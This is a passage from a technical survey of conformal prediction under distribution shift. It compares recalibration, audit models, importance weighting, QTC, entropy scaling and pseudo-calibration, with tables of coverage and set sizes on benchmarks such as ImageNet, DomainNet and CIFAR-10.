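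Recalibration restores average coverage but doesn't change which inputs the classifier is likely to get wrong. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, show that average coverage can hide large differences between inputs. They trained a tumour classifier on tissue images from one hospital, then applied it to a mixture in which 10% of the images came from another hospital. To estimate how reliable the classifier was on each image, they counted how many of the 50 most similar images in a separate sample it had labelled correctly.

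The table gives results with 1,000 labelled images from the mixture. In the least reliable group, the classifier was right on 17% of similar images.

| Method | Coverage, all images | Labels per set, all images | Coverage, least reliable images | Labels per set, least reliable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated cutoff (APS) | 90% | 1.04 | 22% | 1.12 |
| Retrained classifier, then APS | 90% | 1.20 | 89% | 1.35 |
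| Audit model, then APS | 90% | 1.03 | 87% | 1.38 |

Recalibration alone achieved the promised 90% coverage on average, but the prediction sets missed the true label for nearly four in five of the least reliable images. These misses had little effect on the average because, as the table's figures imply, such images made up no more than about 3% of the total.

Zhou and colleagues propose the audit model, a second model trained on some of the new labels to predict whether the classifier is right about an image. If the audit model gives a 20% chance that the classifier's label "tumour" is correct, "tumour" gets a probability of 20% and "no tumour" gets 80%. They then use these probabilities to calibrate APS on the remaining new labels.

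Knowing that the classifier is probably wrong almost identifies the true label when there are only two labels, but not when there are ten. In a similar test on CIFAR-10 with 200 newly labeled images, the audit model raised coverage of the least reliable images from 49% to 85%, but its sets for those images averaged 8.4 of the ten labels.

### Weighting the old examples

Without new labels, one can still reuse the old ones under covariate shift, where the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged. Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that conformal prediction then keeps its guarantee if each held-out example has the weight

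w(x) = (probability of input x in the new data) / (probability of input x in the old data)

Suppose 20% of the old pictures were foggy, 60% of the new ones are, and nothing else has changed. A foggy example gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a clear one gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. This calculation uses three held-out examples and a 50% level, since three are too few for 90%. The new input also counts, because the score of its true label is unknown. To be safe, the method places that score above all the others. The table shows the calculation for a foggy new input.

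| Example | Score of true label | Weight | Share of total weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.10 | 0.5 | 7% | 7% |
| Clear | 0.40 | 0.5 | 7% | 14% |
| Foggy | 0.85 | 3 | 43% | 57% |
| New input, foggy | unknown | 3 | 43% | 100% |

The running total first reaches 50% at the third example, so the cutoff is 0.85. With equal weights, each row would get 25%, and the cutoff would be 0.40. At the 90% level, the three known examples add up to less than the required total, so the list would have to contain every label.

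In practice, people have to estimate the weights, commonly by training a second network to tell new inputs from old ones and converting its probabilities into ratios. Yilmaz and Heckel tried this on DomainNet, a collection of images of objects in six styles, including photographs, sketches and infographics. They used the infographics as the new data. When the calibration data included all six styles, weighting restored the stated coverage. But those data already contained labelled infographics, so it was enough to give them more weight. A related method, designed to give a stricter guarantee, produced sets with nearly every label when the stated coverage was above 90%.

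The weights fail when the old data contain almost nothing like the new inputs. For example, a set of clean photographs has no severely blurred images that could receive a large weight. Correia and Louizos used 300 labelled clean images and 300 unlabelled corrupted ones from ImageNet-C. The stated coverage was 90%, but at the strongest corruption level, actual coverage was 30% with the old cutoff and 48% with estimated weights.

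Label shift has a simpler remedy. Separate cutoffs for each class keep their coverage when only the class frequencies change, and they need no data from the new setting. They would protect the cancer centre that sees more tumours than the screening clinic. But real shifts can change more than the class frequencies. When Han and colleagues calibrated on sketches and tested on photographs, separate cutoffs increased the average set from 4.9 to 13.9 labels, while average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes fell from 87% to 78%.

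### Why inputs alone cannot guarantee coverage

A wildlife camera moved to a new valley might take 1,000 unlabelled pictures. Suppose the classifier is right about 800 of them and labels the other 200 "dog" with 97% probability, so its 90% sets for those 200 contain only "dog". Coverage is 100% if the 200 animals are dogs, but 80% if they are wolves that the classifier mistakes for dogs.

The pictures are the same in both valleys, so any method that uses only the pictures and the old labels must produce the same sets in both. To reach 90% in the second valley, it would have to add "wolf" to at least 100 of the 200 sets, and those additions would be useless in the first valley. Taking more unlabelled pictures wouldn't help, because they would also be the same in both valleys.

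Han and colleagues prove a result of this kind for coverage within each class, including for methods that make random choices. For average coverage, a simple argument shows how large the sets must be. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage whatever the new labels are. Every new picture might show a wolf, so at least 90% of the sets must contain "wolf". The same holds for every other label, so the average set must contain at least 90% of all the labels.

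Assumptions such as covariate shift avoid this by ruling out most of the possible valleys. The methods below instead use the classifier's confidence to detect the shift, because confidence is often lower on unfamiliar data. They would miss the shift in the wolf valley, where the classifier is just as confident about the wolves as it would be about dogs.

### Quantile Thresholded Confidence

Yilmaz and Heckel calibrate on the old data at a stricter level, chosen to bring coverage on the new data to the level the user wants. Their method, Quantile Thresholded Confidence (QTC), compares the probabilities that the network gives its top labels.

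1. Find the confidence value that 10% of the new inputs fall below. Suppose it is 0.40.
2. Count the share of old inputs below the same value. Suppose it is 4%.
3. Find the confidence value that 10% of the old inputs exceed, and count the share of new inputs that exceed it. Suppose this share is 6%.
4. Take the smaller share, 4%, and recalibrate on the old labelled examples at the 96% level.

The two-feature model illustrates the reasoning behind step 2. In this model, the shift makes the misleading feature contradict the label ten times as often, and the sets miss the true label ten times as often. Low confidence occurs only when the two features conflict, so ten times as many inputs also fall below any low confidence value. For 98% coverage, step 2 gives a miss rate of 0.2% on the old data. Sets with that rate will miss the intended 2% of the new labels, whereas the old cutoff would miss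 20%. Yilmaz and Heckel prove that step 2 gives the right coverage for TPS in this model as the sample sizes grow.

The full QTC method recovered much, and in some cases nearly all, of the coverage lost on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and collections of unfamiliar subtypes such as Living-17. Networks trained on 90 artificially corrupted versions of ImageNet to predict the right cutoff from confidence helped less and were inconsistent. This suggests that the link between confidence and coverage under blur or noise doesn't carry over well to sketches and new photographs.

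On the DomainNet infographics, QTC did worse than weighting when the calibration data included all six styles, and slightly better when they included only photographs. In the same test, the network was so confident that the value found in step 3 was at or near 1.0, and using that step alone did not improve coverage.

If the network became more confident on the new data, both estimates would exceed 10%, so QTC would recalibrate at a level below 90% and make the sets smaller. If that confidence were misplaced, the adjustment would lower coverage further.

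### Scaling by entropy

Kasa and colleagues compute the entropy, or spread, of the softmax probabilities for each new input and find the value u that 90% of these entropies fall below. They then multiply every softmax probability by u, or by u² in a stronger version, and apply the old TPS cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.15 and u is 2, a label needs a probability of 0.075 to enter the set, or 0.0375 in the stronger version. If u is below 1, they use 1 instead, so the sets never become smaller.

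Because of this last rule, the method never changes the old cutoff for tasks with two labels. With natural logarithms, the entropy of two probabilities can't exceed 0.69, so u always counts as 1.

An extended version also trains the network on the new inputs to make more decisive predictions. The table gives coverage at the 90% level, with the average number of labels in brackets. The last two columns use the stronger scaling.

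| New data | Softmax-threshold sets | Old TPS cutoff | Entropy scaling | Scaling and updated network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 88% (11.7) | 81% (2.5) | 91% (7.6) | 91% (8.7) |
| ImageNet-R | 69% (20.9) | 50% (3.4) | 72% (23.3) | 80% (16.1) |
| ImageNet-A | 14% (12.7) | 3% (3.4) | 27% (15.1) | 30% (10.1) |
| iWildCam, animals | 76% (2.5) | 84% (3.9) | 88% (5.5) | 89% (5.6) |
| RXRX1, cells | 48% (6.4) | 84% (81.8) | 90% (137) | 93% (177) |
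| FMOW, satellite images | 83% (5.8) | 87% (6.2) | 96% (15.3) | 94% (16.4) |

The first two columns compare the uncorrected rule with a source-calibrated cutoff on natural shifts. Softmax-threshold sets contained the true label more often on the three ImageNet collections, as expected against TPS. The calibrated cutoff had higher coverage on the other three datasets, by 36 percentage points on the cell images. Its sets there were about 13 times as large, so the network was probably very overconfident on the old cell images too, and calibration had corrected for that before the shift.

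On ImageNet-R, entropy scaling raised coverage by only 3 points over the uncorrected rule and made the sets 2.4 labels larger. Updating the network did better on both coverage and set size, which a new cutoff alone can't do unless the old sets were badly constructed. Every version failed on ImageNet-A, apparently because the network, a ResNet-50, was so confident in many of its errors there that entropy couldn't identify them.

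Kasa and colleagues also tested a stream of images whose corruption gradually increased. They compared their extended method with five online methods, which use the true label after each prediction to adjust the cutoff. Four of the five reached 90% coverage with sets averaging between 101 and 417 labels. The extended method reached 88% with sets averaging 22 labels, without being given the true labels. But in its worst stretch of 128 images, its coverage was 20 points off target, compared with 5 to 7 points for those four.

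Correia and Louizos tested entropy scaling and their own method on ImageNet-C. Their method reweights the old examples using two sets of stand-in labels for the new inputs, one drawn from the network's probabilities and the other completely at random. They expect the true labels' scores to lie between those of the two sets. The table gives coverage at the 90% level and set sizes for three corruption strengths.

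| Cutoff | Strength 1 | Strength 3 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 79% (2.7) | 59% (3.3) | 30% (3.3) |
| Estimated input weights | 84% (5.3) | 72% (12.7) | 48% (29.4) |
| Entropy scaling | 97% (42.4) | 94% (119) | 86% (282) |
| Stand-in labels | 95% (29.4) | 94% (123) | 84% (266) |
| True labels from the new data | 90% (10.7) | 90% (80.1) | 90% (339) |

At strength 1, entropy scaling gave coverage 7 points above the target, with sets four times as large as necessary. At strength 5, a new cutoff can restore coverage, but even the correct one gave sets with a third of all the labels, because it can't recover the information that the corruption removed from the network's predictions.

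When Correia and Louizos also changed how common each class was, entropy scaling's coverage at strength 5 fell from 86% to 31%, and its average set shrank from 282 labels to 4. Changing the class frequencies wouldn't normally make a network so much more certain, so something specific to their set-up may have contributed. Their own method's coverage stayed at 84%.

### Treating guesses as labels

Pseudo-calibration replaces the missing labels with the classifier's own predictions. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) analyse this method and propose an improved version in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*.

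Each label's score is the highest raw output among the other labels minus the label's own. The top label therefore has a negative score, and all the others have positive ones. If every top label is treated as the true label, the cutoff for an 80% level is the value that 80% of the top labels score below. Since that cutoff is negative, each set contains either the top label or nothing. About 80% of the sets contain a label, however severe the shift, and coverage can never exceed the classifier's accuracy.

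The improved version makes the guesses less trusting.

1. Choose a limit on entropy.
2. Keep the classifier's guess for inputs below the limit, and substitute a random label for inputs above it.
3. Using labelled old data, pick the highest limit whose resulting cutoff still covers 80% of the true labels.
4. Apply the same limit to the new inputs and calculate a new cutoff from the mixture of guesses and random labels.

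Random labels usually have high scores. If the classifier is uncertain about more of the new inputs, more of them get random labels, and the cutoff rises.

Siahkali and colleagues prove lower bounds on coverage for both versions, assuming that the label frequencies stay the same and the inputs change by a limited amount. The bounds depend on the classifier's loss and can be far below the stated level. For mildly altered CIFAR-100 images, the bound was 17% for plain guesses, whose actual coverage was 42%, and 36% for the improved version, whose actual coverage was 93%.

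They also tested ten small CIFAR-10 classifiers at a stated coverage level of 80% on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newly collected sets of photographs in the same ten categories. One of the methods they compared, WQLCP, enlarges the prediction sets according to how badly a network trained on old images reconstructs the new ones.

| Cutoff | CIFAR-10.1 coverage | Labels per set | CIFAR-10.2 coverage | Labels per set |
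|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 66% | 0.89 | 64% | 0.89 |
| Plain guesses | 63% | 0.80 | 60% | 0.81 |
| Entropy scaling | 71% | 1.01 | 68% | 0.99 |
| Guesses and random labels | 92% | 2.32 | 88% | 2.14 |
| WQLCP | 98% | 3.80 | 96% | 3.73 |
| True labels from the new data | 80% | 1.35 | 79% | 1.48 |

Resetting the cutoff with plain guesses at the labels did worse than keeping the old cutoff. The improved version met the coverage target on both datasets with smaller sets than WQLCP, but on CIFAR-10.1 its coverage was 12 points above the target and its sets were 72% larger than those produced by resetting the cutoff with true labels.

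That extra coverage doesn't mean the method has better information about individual photographs, because methods that apply one cutoff to the same score can produce only the same range of sets, from short to long, and differ only in the cutoff they use. When Siahkali and colleagues adjusted the improved version to cover exactly 80% of altered images, its average set size was within 0.01 labels of the size with true labels. Using the old cutoff for a higher stated level would also have raised coverage on CIFAR-10.1. It is hard to know how much higher that level should be, and the improved version set the cutoff too high here.

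The method could also set the cutoff too low. On MNIST digits with a strong mixture of noise, displacement and changes in contrast and brightness, its prediction sets contained the true label 76% of the time and averaged 2.65 labels. Under an even stronger mixture, coverage fell to 53% and the average set shrank to 2.27 labels, whereas the correct cutoff would have given 5.5 labels. The classifier was probably too confident in many of its wrong guesses, so they stayed below the entropy limit and were counted as true.

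With many labels, the random substitutes can push the cutoff much too high, because a random label out of 1,000 usually ranks hundreds of places below the top. On ImageNet-C, with a 90% coverage target, the improved version covered 99% of the images with sets averaging 508 labels, while using the true labels gave sets averaging 145.

On CIFAR-10.1, the methods that used no new labels had coverage 9 to 18 points above or below the 80% target. Ordinary recalibration with 100 labelled photographs from that dataset would have averaged about 80% coverage, with a standard deviation of 4 points.
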